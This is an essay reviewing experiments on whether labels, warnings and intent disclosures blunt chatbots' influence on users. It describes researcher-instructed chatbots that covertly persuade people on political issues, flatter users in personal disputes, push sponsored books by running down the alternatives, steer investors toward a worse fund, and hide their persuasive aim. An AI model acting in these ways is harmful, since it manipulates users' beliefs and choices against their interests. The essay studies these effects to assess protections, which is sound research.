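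The researchers also varied what came with the answer. One group saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Two groups got a button that let them check whether evidence supported the answer. One of these had to click it before going on, and the other could choose whether to. A fourth group got no warning or button. The icon alone didn't lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked to check. When checking was optional, nearly half of people checked.

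People who choose to check may already be more suspicious, so a fairer test would compare everyone who had the option to check with everyone who didn't. The experiment also used only false answers, so it can't show whether the button would confirm true ones, as it should.

The effort needed to check an answer seems to matter a good deal. Blanchard and colleagues report that people relied less on wrong answers when the AI cited its sources, which make an answer easier to check. Explanations without sources made people rely more on right and wrong answers alike, perhaps because an explained answer feels complete.

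Specific warnings also look more promising than general ones. The review describes research by Cabrera and others in which people who received short descriptions of where an AI tended to fail became better at catching its errors in three kinds of task. For the tissue samples, a comparable notice might read "This assistant often misjudges samples that are nearly half dark and half light." A participant could then follow the AI on the easy samples and check the close ones more carefully.

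A company can write such a notice only if it knows its model's weaknesses, and a chatbot that answers questions on any subject has many more weaknesses than a tissue classifier. Companies could at least warn people about risky subjects, such as medicine, but Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the subject to see whether people check an answer about a drug dose more carefully than one about a film.

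### An assistant that finishes people's sentences

Biased writing help often contains no wrong answer for users to catch. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, published in *Science Advances*, in which 2,582 people wrote short essays on political and social questions. As some of them typed, an AI that the researchers had instructed to favour one side suggested continuations of about 24 words, which they could accept by pressing Tab.

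In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Those who got AI suggestions in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point closer to that view, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote without help. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who never accepted a suggestion. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, and their attitudes moved less. If the suggestions had worked only by giving people good arguments, the list should have worked about as well.

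In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 participants weeks beforehand. The suggestions leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified crops, and right on fracking and voting rights for felons, as Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* explains. People's opinions again shifted towards the AI's position, while the opinions of those who wrote without it did not change. Most people who got biased suggestions thought the AI was reasonable and balanced, and most disagreed that it had influenced them.

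The researchers warned some participants before they wrote and debriefed others straight afterwards. Neither group shifted less than people who heard nothing about the bias, even though a warning seemed well suited to this case because people hadn't spotted the bias themselves. Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, says the team told people to be careful because "the AI is going to be (or was) biased", while Scientific American describes the advance warning as one about possible misinformation from the AI. If the wording did stress misinformation, it may have been a poor fit for this bias, since accurate suggestions can still push an essay in one direction.

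The result also doesn't rule out a small benefit. The researchers divided 1,097 people among four topics and several conditions, so they could easily have missed a warning's effect if it removed, say, a tenth of the shift. But they had expected a clear reduction, because similar warnings have worked against misinformation, and they didn't find one.

Their explanation is that people were partly persuading themselves. Suppose a woman with no firm view on fracking writes an essay about it, and the AI's suggestions keep steering her towards its benefits. She may adjust her opinion to match what she wrote, to avoid feeling inconsistent. She may infer from her own essay that she must be in favour. Or the benefits may come to mind more easily because she has been writing about them. The experiments weren't designed to tell these possibilities apart, but a warning about the AI would do little in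 any of them, because even if she discounts the AI's opinion, she has no reason to discount her own essay. A debriefing comes even later, after she has finished writing.

This work extends a 2023 study by Maurice Jakesch and others, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, which AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) summarises. Autocomplete has since become much more common, and email programs now offer to write whole messages. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work better if it appeared next to each biased suggestion as people wrote. Such a warning would at least reach people before they had put the thought into their own words, but a company that could identify each biased suggestion could remove it instead.

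### When people think the AI is against them

One bias warning has clearly reduced an AI's influence. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked 2,144 Americans to discuss an economic question with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each person held a view that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. The model had to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

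Before the conversation, one group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party. Republicans read that the data contained a lot of progressive material, and Democrats read that it contained a lot of conservative material. A second group read a stronger version, which also covered the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and showed him with either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. A third group read only that AI systems in general may be biased, and a control group read nothing.

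In the control group, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the lighter partisan warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, so the warnings reduced the persuasive effect by 23% and 28%, respectively. Both reduced it significantly more than the general notice did. Among people who had firmly held the misconception, 34.4% of the control group gave it up entirely, compared with 22.1% of those who read the stronger warning.

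Unlike the usual warnings, these name the direction of the bias and make it personal. The transcripts suggest this worked by making people engage more, since those who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more instead of losing interest. But it is a rather aggressive way to make users careful, and a company is unlikely to introduce its own product with a photograph meant to annoy users.

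The warnings didn't protect anyone here either. If the economists are right, people who resisted the AI kept a mistaken belief that they would otherwise have given up. The same resistance would be useful against a chatbot that spread falsehoods, but DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't test one, so nobody knows whether warned people can tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. Politicians can also make this kind of accusation whether or not it is fair. A party that wanted its supporters to ignore accurate answers about tax cuts could tell them that the chatbot was biased against the party.

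Even the stronger warning left almost three-quarters of the persuasive effect in place.

### A chatbot that takes the user's side

A flattering chatbot is harder to resist than an opponent because people like what it tells them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and others, 2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI were less willing to repair the relationship than people who used a more balanced AI. They also trusted the flattering AI more, rated its answers higher, and were more inclined to use it again.

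Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether warnings could prevent this. Their 2,610 participants had each been in a real dispute, such as one about excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business. Each participant discussed the dispute over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's behaviour as justified and to suggest actions, such as an apology, only if the user asked about them.

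One group saw no banner above the chat. A second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third saw "This chatbot is AI", followed by "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth group's banner added that such agreement had been found to harm users' relationships and well-being. The banners stayed on the screen throughout.

The table gives each banner's effect (d) relative to no banner, with 95% intervals for the last two rows. A banner that protected people would lower their belief that they were in the right and raise their willingness to make amends.

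| Outcome | AI-identity disclosure | Flattery warning | Flattery warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No clear change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Seeing it as objective | No clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No clear change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in being in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
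| Willingness to make amends | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Both flattery warnings made people think slightly less of the chatbot, but neither reliably changed what people thought of their own behaviour or what they meant to do about the dispute.

The intervals rule out large benefits. For the flattery warnings, they exclude an improvement of more than about d = 0.2 in people's belief that they were in the right, and of more than 0.17 in their willingness to make amends. The plain flattery warning could still have had a benefit above the team's preset limit of 0.15 on both measures. For the warning that mentioned harms, the data rule out a benefit above 0.15 on willingness to make amends, where the estimated effect was almost exactly zero, but not on people's belief that they were in the right.

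Ibrahim and colleagues describe their result as a gap between how people see an AI and how much it influences them. The gap is fairly clear for willingness to make amends, but less clear for people's belief that they were in the right. The warning that mentioned harms lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11, which was significant, and lowered this belief by nearly the same amount, 0.09, which wasn't. It may be more accurate to conclude that the warnings had small effects on everything, and that the study was a little too small to confirm the effect on this belief, one of the outcomes that matter most.

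The experiment also didn't include a balanced chatbot, so it can't show what share of the flattery's effect the warnings removed. Participants stated their intentions after a single conversation, and nobody checked whether they later apologised.

In *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, Marvel and Ju (2026) studied flattery in political conversations. According to Ibrahim and colleagues' summary, warning labels didn't stop a flattering AI from making people overconfident. The two studies agree on subjects where people have already taken a side and like being told they are right.

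A flattering assistant doesn't always make people's decisions worse, though. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that an ordinary language model flattered its users, but talking to it still made their choices more alike on average, not more extreme. They also became more accurate on questions that had a right answer. Their choices converged less when the model was made more flattering. The paper cautions that politics and personal conflicts may be different. Still, if a warning put people off a mildly flattering assistant that was giving them useful information, their decisions could get worse.

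### Why distrust doesn't remove influence

Warnings have worked best where people could check the AI's output themselves. Someone who doubts a recommendation about a tissue sample can look at the cells again, and someone who doubts an answer to an LSAT question can reread the passage. Users have no similar way to settle doubts about whether the death penalty is just or who was to blame for a quarrel. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people in the third tissue experiment followed recommendations that they could have seen were wrong, and people who had read that ChatGPT favoured the other party resisted it without checking anything.

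It may also matter whether people write their own arguments or the AI's. Participants who expected a hostile chatbot wrote counterarguments, and doing so pulled them away from the AI's position. The autocomplete had the opposite effect because it led people to write its arguments. Notices that reveal a chatbot's aim, some of which have reduced persuasion, also concern conversations in which people can reply.

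Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's flattery influences people by making them feel understood. Their warnings lowered people's opinion of the chatbot but did not change how understood, validated and cared for people felt. They cite earlier research on human flattery, which found that it affected people's behaviour even when they knew it was insincere. If a man has quarrelled with his sister and a chatbot tells him that anyone would have lost their temper, he may feel better about himself even while he reads a banner explaining why it would say that.

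A simpler possibility is that the warning doesn't tell the man what his sister thought. Cheng and others found that the flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. The banner might make him doubt the chatbot's verdict, but he would need to know his sister's side to reach a better verdict himself.

He may also believe that the warning is meant for other people, just as most participants in the autocomplete experiments denied that the AI had influenced them. The flattery warning makes this easy because it describes what the chatbot does "even when you are wrong". A man who is sure he was right can accept the warning and still conclude that the chatbot agreed with him because he was right.

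Different wordings could help separate these explanations. A banner could say "This chatbot has heard only your side" and ask the user to describe the quarrel as the other person would. If people then became more willing to make amends, the missing viewpoint was probably a large part of the problem. If they stayed just as sure of themselves, the feeling of being understood would be the more likely cause, and the chatbot would have to change how it talks to people. Ibrahim and colleagues propose one such change, in which the chatbot asks questions about the situation before taking anyone's side.

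## Does a "Sponsored" label protect people from a chatbot that sells?

A chatbot may flatter its users without anyone having planned it, but somebody usually earns money when it steers them towards a product. The standard remedy is a sponsorship disclosure, such as the word "Sponsored" beside the product.

The evidence so far suggests that a "Sponsored" label offers weak protection. In an experimental bookshop, the share of people who chose a promoted book was 61% without a label and a warning and 56% with both, a difference that could be due to chance. In an experiment with investment funds, people followed a chatbot from a bank with a disclosed financial interest just as readily as a chatbot with no stated owner. But the bookshop experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the investors never learned which fund would earn the bank money.

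### Advertising in chatbots in late 2026

Chatbot advertising has grown quickly. ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), which announced a new visual ad format. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how a language model infers what the user wants from the conversation, runs an auction and places the ads. OpenAI changed its advertising rules four times between March and August and now allows some ads for health and financial products, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026).

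Google shows ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. In October it announced that it would extend these ads to ten more countries, including India, Australia and Canada, and that Americans would also see them when they asked follow-up questions. Google promises clear labels that set the ads apart from ordinary recommendations (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). By November, a single answer to a shopper could contain four sponsored placements (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows*).

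When OpenAI announced its plans for ads in January 2026, it said it would label them, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. As long as that holds, a label only has to show the user which part of the screen is the ad, but labeling is harder when the chatbot giving the advice is also selling.

OpenAI moved closer to that in September, when it began testing "Sponsored Agents". Its *Reimagining advertising with AI* explains that someone who clicks an ad in ChatGPT can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by a business. Most of these users presumably know that a business is behind the agent, since they clicked an ad to reach it, but they may not know how much to discount what it tells them.

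### A bookshop with a sales pitch

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose, but the researchers paid them its price instead because of a logistical problem discovered after the experiment. For every search, the software randomly picked a fifth of the results to be "sponsored".

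One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four talked to a chatbot that showed them five books at a time. It ran on one of five leading models of the time, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. For one of these four groups, the chatbot listed the sponsored book first but didn't promote it. For the other three, the researchers told it to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. One of these groups got no disclosure, another got a "Sponsored" label and an advance warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and for the third, the chatbot promoted the book subtly enough that people wouldn't notice.

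| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Said they noticed bias | Score for spotting sponsored books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first, no persuasion | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot, no disclosure | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, label and warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot, told to be subtle | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

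People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but the sales pitch more than doubled the share who chose a sponsored book. The small effect of talking to a chatbot alone is somewhat reassuring about ads that only appear beside an answer, at least while the chatbot stays neutral.

The 35.1% in the last column is an average score, not the share of people who saw the label. People who said they had noticed bias named the books they thought the chatbot had favoured, and their score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Everyone else scored zero. When asked about "bias", 60% of the people shown labels said they had noticed none, even though they had read that the chatbot would promote some books. Some may have missed the labels, and others may have seen them but not considered an openly labelled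 promotion to be bias.

Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the label but didn't think of the chatbot's arguments as a sales pitch. At the end of the experiment, participants could swap their book for $1, and they could choose again after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and what the chatbot had been trying to do. After this explanation, the share who kept their book fell by 5.0 percentage points in the group with labels and by 5.2 points in the group without any disclosure. This fits the researchers' suspicion, because the explanation should have changed fewer minds in the group with labels if the label and warning had already told people what they needed to know. But the numbers are small. Of the 400 people with labels, 23 gave up their book after the explanation and three decided to keep theirs after all.

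It's also unclear how much the persuasion harmed anyone. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others, and people in every group were about equally confident that their book would suit them. A real shop would promote whichever books earned it the most, and those could be worse for readers.

### Could the label have helped a little?

The researchers had predicted that disclosure would reduce sponsored choices. Sponsored choices were 5.7 percentage points lower with disclosure, with a 95% interval from a drop of 12.6 to a rise of 1.1. A stricter interval, which allows for the ten comparisons among the five groups, runs from a drop of 15.2 to a rise of 3.8. Both intervals include zero, but they also include drops large enough to matter to a regulator. If the true drop is 5.7 points, disclosure would lead 57,000 of every million shoppers to choose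 a different book.

The researchers planned groups of about 400 people, enough to detect a difference of around ten points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 5.7 points, they would have needed nearly 1,200 people in each group.

In the experiment, disclosure left most of the chatbot's influence in place. The sales pitch raised the share of sponsored choices by 34.4 percentage points compared with the chatbot that didn't try to persuade. The best estimate is that disclosure removed about a sixth of this increase, and even at the most favourable end of the stricter interval, it removed less than half.

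The comparison is also weaker because the two groups took part at different times. People who didn't see the label took part between 19 and 26 January 2026, and those who did between 9 and 11 February, so people weren't randomly assigned to see the label. Both groups came from the same recruitment site and passed the same screening, so they were probably similar. But news about ads in chatbots during the two weeks in between, for example, could have made the second group warier, which would make the label look more effective than it was.

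The researchers also told the chatbot to identify sponsored books whenever it discussed them in the disclosure condition, and never to mention sponsorship in the other. Its sales pitch was otherwise much the same, except that with disclosure it occasionally presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. The experiment therefore tested a warning, a label and a slightly different sales pitch together, and can't show what each contributed.

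Comparing the labelled chatbot with the subtle one is cleaner, because those two groups took part at the same time. The subtle chatbot had no label and used a softer pitch to avoid suspicion. It sold 14.8 points less than the labelled chatbot, which used a hard sell. This suggests that the strength of the pitch matters more than the label. It doesn't justify subtle chatbots, though, because people rarely noticed the softer pitch.

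### The label is on one book, but the pitch covers all five

A "Sponsored" label warns shoppers only about the book that carries it, but the chatbot did much of its selling through what it wrote about the other books. It often kept their descriptions flat and brief or added discouraging caveats. Even with labels, its descriptions of sponsored books were 64 words longer on average.

The more the chatbot played down the other books in a conversation, the more likely the person was to choose the sponsored one. Heavy praise for the sponsored book didn't predict people's choices, but the chatbot praised nearly all the sponsored books, so the effect of praise is hard to measure. The researchers also didn't assign these tactics at random, so something else about the conversations could explain the pattern.

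The label may have done so little partly because it gives people a reason to doubt only what the chatbot says about the sponsored book, although the experiment didn't test this. Suppose a chatbot recommending thrillers calls the sponsored book impossible to put down and says that another one starts slowly. A reader who sees the label may discount the praise, but has no obvious reason to discount the criticism of the other book, which has no label. A notice about the whole conversation, such as "This assistant is paid to recommend some of these books over others", might work better. The advance warning was closer to this, but people read it before they had heard any of the pitch.

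### Two funds, one of them always worse

Taste in books is personal, so nobody could say which participants had made a mistake. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) avoided this problem by having people choose between two investment funds, one of which was always worse.

In each of six periods, each investor received 100 units of play money and decided how much to put into a fund. They saw the fees only after deciding. Fund A charged 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units from each payment and 3% of the final value. The table shows how much of each payment would be left after fees if the market neither rose nor fell.

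| Payment per period | Fund A | Fund B | Better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units | (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.68 | (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.68 | A |
| 100 units | (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.18 | (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.18 | B |

Fund A was better for payments of up to 66 units, and Fund B for larger ones. Both funds tracked the same index, so market movements multiplied both results equally and never changed which fund was better. Even so, only 63.7% of people without advice chose the better fund.

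Other investors could ask an adviser before choosing. Some had a chatbot with no stated owner, and some had one they believed their bank provided. The researchers ran both chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and instructed them to favour a randomly chosen fund. A third group had a human adviser, another participant who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund the adviser had to promote. A smaller group of 200 investors had advisers who said they worked in financial advice.

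| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no stated owner | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay human adviser, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional human adviser, interest disclosed | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Compared with no advice, the chatbot without a stated owner raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. A warning that made people ignore this chatbot would have protected those steered toward the worse fund but deprived the others of useful advice.

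Even people who chose well on their own were vulnerable. Among investors who had put in 67 units or more, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only 47.9% did when the bank's chatbot promoted the wrong fund. Some of these investors may have chosen correctly only by following a rule of thumb, such as picking the lower percentage fee. A chatbot can probably talk people out of a rule of thumb more easily than out of a calculation.

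The losses were tiny, however. With average market growth, someone who paid in 100 units each period and chose the wrong fund lost about 22 units, worth less than six pence. Investors couldn't easily tell how little was at stake, but they knew it wasn't their pension, and might have checked the advice more carefully if it had been.

### Telling investors about the bank's interest

The instructions told investors who used the bank's chatbot that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on which fund they chose. The researchers expected this to make people sceptical. But when the chatbot promoted the worse fund, these investors chose correctly only 0.8 percentage points more often than those whose chatbot had no stated owner. The standard error implies a 95% interval from about 7 points lower to 9 points higher. As in the bookshop study, the data are consistent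 with a modest benefit, but not with one large enough to undo most of the harm.

The disclosure was also weak. It was a sentence in the instructions, which people read before they saw the fees or talked to the chatbot, and it didn't identify the fund that would earn the bank its bonus. A careful investor might have guessed that the bank would profit from whatever its chatbot recommended, but many people probably didn't think it through. A message beside the recommendation, such as "The bank earns more if you choose Fund A", would have shown them which fund the chatbot was biased toward. Greubel and colleagues didn't test a disclosure that specific.

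The bank's involvement may also have affected the result, because investors in this group learned about it and the bank's interest together. If they assumed that a bank knows a lot about funds, the added credibility could have cancelled out their suspicion. A third group, with the bank's chatbot but no disclosed interest, could have separated the two effects. The researchers also ran the groups one after another, on different days, and the groups differed somewhat in where people came from and what jobs they did, though adjusting for these differences hardly changed the result.

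The bank's chatbot was more persuasive than the lay human advisers, whose investors received the same disclosure. Compared with those advisers, it raised the share of correct choices by 9.9 points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 13.6 points when it promoted the worse one. The comparison with professional advisers is much less certain. When they promoted the worse fund, they reduced correct choices almost as much as the chatbots did, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The experiment also had no group of human advisers whose interest stayed secret, so it can't show whether disclosure works better for human advisers than for chatbots.

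### What people think of hidden ads

Brian Tang, Kang Shin and colleagues studied ads worked into a chatbot's answers. Their 179 participants used a chatbot without ads, one with unlabelled personalised ads, or one with labelled personalised ads. People struggled to spot the ads, and they rated the answers with unlabelled ads more highly. Once they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive. People who wanted to change their ad settings tended to ask the chatbot instead of using the disclosure.

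This experiment was small and measured opinions more than choices, so it can't show whether labels protect people. Its results do show why companies might be tempted to make labels faint. If users like the answers better when they don't know about the ads, an honest company risks looking worse than a rival that hides them.

### Which findings about human advisers apply to chatbots?

Experiments with human advisers found several reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest can work or fail. Some depend on how clients think, so they should apply to any adviser. Others depend on the adviser's conscience or on the relationship between two people, and both are different when the adviser is a chatbot. The table separates what chatbot experiments have tested from what is only inferred.

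| Finding about human advisers | Does it apply to chatbots? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Clients discount biased advice too little | Probably | Tested with books and funds, though neither test was ideal |
| Advisers exaggerate more after disclosure | Possibly, through the company that instructs the chatbot | Inference |
| Clients feel pressure to please the adviser | Probably less | Partly tested with books |
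| Advisers give up a conflict that they would have to disclose | Possibly, but the company would have to decide | Inference |
| Reputation keeps advisers honest | Only if users can recognise bad advice | Inference from people's ratings and choices |

**People may discount the advice too little.** In the coin-jar experiments, people who learned about a conflict of interest lowered their guesses, but not by enough. The same thing may be harder to see when people choose between books or funds, because a small drop in trust may not change their choice. If a chatbot made one book seem much better than the others, many shoppers could have trusted the labelled chatbot a little less and still bought what it recommended.

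Moral licensing may make human advisers exaggerate more after a disclosure. A chatbot doesn't earn the commission, so the licensing would have to affect the people who write its instructions. A marketing manager who would hesitate to order a hard sell might think it fair if the word "Sponsored" is on the screen. The bookshop experiment couldn't detect this effect because the researchers wrote the instructions themselves and ordered a hard sell whether or not the label appeared.

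A company could also end up with a pushier chatbot without anyone feeling that the label licenses pushiness. Suppose it adjusts its chatbot every week to increase sales, and a new labelling law causes sales to dip. The company would keep the adjustments that restore sales, which might include presenting sponsorship as a mark of quality or finding more faults in the other products. Routine testing would then have the same effect as strategic exaggeration by a human adviser. A label might therefore protect people less after a year than in the first week, and a one-off experiment with fixed instructions would miss the change.

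**Pressure to please.** In the lottery experiments by Sah and colleagues, far more people took the worse lottery after the adviser disclosed a personal interest in it, because refusing felt awkward. In the bookshop, where shoppers had nobody in front of them to disappoint, sponsored choices fell slightly with disclosure. Even the stricter interval rules out a rise of more than about four points, compared with the 34-point rise in the first lottery experiment. The fund experiment can't show whether investors felt this pressure, because they didn't know which choice would please the bank.

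The pressure could return with a companion chatbot. A widower who has talked to the same companion every evening for a year may find it hard to turn down a subscription it recommends, even though he knows it's a machine. Both experiments used a single short conversation with a chatbot that people had never used before, so neither tested anything close to this.

Disclosure protected clients best when it led advisers to turn down the pay that created their conflict of interest. With a chatbot, only the company behind it can make that decision. A bank might give up the commission on one savings account, but advertising is a whole line of business for Google and OpenAI. A "Sponsored" label is unlikely to shame them into giving it up, because people are already used to the word from search engines.

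**Reputation.** Human advisers gave better advice when clients could find out how earlier advice had turned out and take their business elsewhere. But the bookshop's customers would have seen little to complain about. Those who faced the sales pitch were as confident in their choice as those who used the search page, and gave the chatbot higher ratings. The investors weren't much better at recognising bad advice. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the bank's chatbot 3.98 on average when it promoted the better fund and 3.76 when it promoted the worse one.

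## Does revealing a chatbot's purpose and instructions reduce its influence?

Shoppers can learn from a "Sponsored" label that money is involved, but not what the company has told the chatbot to do. An intent disclosure gives the chatbot's aim and, in its fullest form, the company's instructions.

In a British experiment, disclosing a political chatbot's intent roughly halved its influence, while labelling it as AI made no detectable difference. In two American experiments, influence fell by a similar amount after people read that AI can be told to persuade. But all three were about political opinions, and in the British one people were mostly resisting accurate information.

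### Knowing that someone wants to persuade you

The idea behind intent disclosures comes from consumer research. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) complained that theories of persuasion had ignored what they called persuasion knowledge, which is what people know about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to cope with them. Suppose a shop assistant tells a customer that a jacket makes him look ten years younger. The customer may buy it if he takes this as an honest opinion, but he may look in the mirror again first if he remembers that assistants flatter people to sell clothes.

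People can use what they know about persuasion only if they realise that someone is trying to persuade them. A notice should therefore help when it reveals an aim that people didn't know about, and do little when the aim was already obvious. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite Boerman and colleagues' research on sponsored Facebook posts to support this. The theory also gives little reason to expect much from telling people they are talking to an AI, because they may still not know what its owner wants them to think.

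### A campaign chatbot with its instructions on show

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 began to apply. Each of their 1,500 British participants rated one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a chatbot that argued for the policy, and then rated it again. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, with instructions to rely on facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade anyone. The instructions came from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in which talking to an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a message it had written.

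The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups. One group saw an ordinary chat window. Another first saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a sentence saying they were about to talk to a chatbot, and a banner repeated this during the chat. The third group saw the same card with the position the chatbot would argue for, the first part of its instructions word for word, a note on the kind of arguments it would use, and a statement that it had been instructed to hide its aim. Anyone shown a card had to stay on it for at least ten seconds. The chatbot couldn't adapt to the notices because its software received no information about who had seen which.

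| | No notice | AI label | AI label and intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the chatbot's position | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | 6.3 points |
| Knew they had talked to an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Used a phrase such as "not convinced" in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Chatbot's factual claims rated accurate | 96.3% | 95.6% | 95.2% |

The equivalence test showed that any effect of the AI label was below the preset limit of 3.7 points. The data also ruled out a reduction of more than about 2 points, less than a sixth of the chatbot's effect. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, but nearly everyone without a label also knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave people almost no new information.

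The intent disclosure cut the shift by 6.8 points compared with no notice (95% interval 4.4 to 9.2). People who saw it were also more aware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, scoring 0.71 points higher on a seven-point scale of persuasion knowledge than the group with only the AI label (d = 0.49). They found the chatbot colder and more manipulative, and reported arguing with it more in their heads. They weren't significantly angrier, though, and they wrote slightly more messages than people without a notice, so they weren't just refusing to engage.

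They also found the methods of the campaign behind the chatbot less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it. Both ratings shifted by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, whereas the AI label had no such effect.

The researchers presented the chat to everyone as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so even people without a notice had a strong hint about its aim. This complicates the theory, because the card can't have worked only by revealing that someone wanted to persuade users. It may have made people think about an aim they would otherwise have overlooked, or its details may have mattered.

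### Resisting accurate arguments

About 96% of the chatbot's 12,681 factual claims passed an automated fact-check, so the people who resisted it were mostly resisting accurate information. But a campaign for a flat tax could cite ten true facts in favour of the tax and leave out ten against, and a voter who knows this has good reason to discount what she hears.

But the experiment had no dishonest or even-handed chatbot for comparison, so it can't show whether an intent disclosure improves discernment. If a health service used a chatbot to encourage vaccination, the same kind of card might halve its effect too. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recognise this trade-off and worry that people will transfer their dislike of the method to the cause.

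### What could weaken the effect

Even in the experiment, the disclosure removed only half of the chatbot's influence, partly because some people didn't take in the card. Afterwards, 79.1% remembered its message. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the card reduced persuasion by about 8.6 points among those who remembered, which would still leave roughly a third of the effect.

The researchers tested one model with one set of instructions, and deliberately chose issues on which AI had been persuasive before. The choice of issues probably matters less than it might seem, because the disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.2 points on the less persuadable half of the issues and 7.6 on the more persuadable half. They also estimated a reduction on every one of the 60 issues, but their statistical method pulls each estimate towards the overall average, which makes it more likely that all 60 would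 show a reduction.

Participants had to stay in the chat for at least two rounds. In everyday life, someone who read the card could close the window, so a real disclosure might protect people more than the experiment suggests. But repetition would probably make it less protective, as it did with the warnings about phone apps.

Participants also reported their opinion minutes after reading that a chatbot was trying to change it. Some may have understated how much the chatbot had swayed them, because they didn't want to look gullible or had guessed what the researchers expected. A follow-up weeks later, presented as a separate survey, would be a better test.

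The disclosure also depends on the honesty of whoever runs the chatbot. A campaign could publish mild instructions but give the chatbot much more aggressive ones, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

### A general warning did about as well

The card in the British experiment combined the chatbot's aim, its method and its orders to conceal, so the experiment can't show which part worked. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a much less detailed disclosure with 3,208 Americans. Some participants read a short warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning didn't reveal whether the chatbot they were about to use had such a prompt, though it always did.

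In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. One group in the second experiment also learned that the AI had instructions to make them agree or disagree with the statement they were discussing.

Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, the general warning reduced it by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5. The difference between the two warnings was far from significant, but the groups were fairly small. Based on the published figures, the specific warning could have been about three points better or worse than the general one, so it is too early to conclude that the details don't matter.

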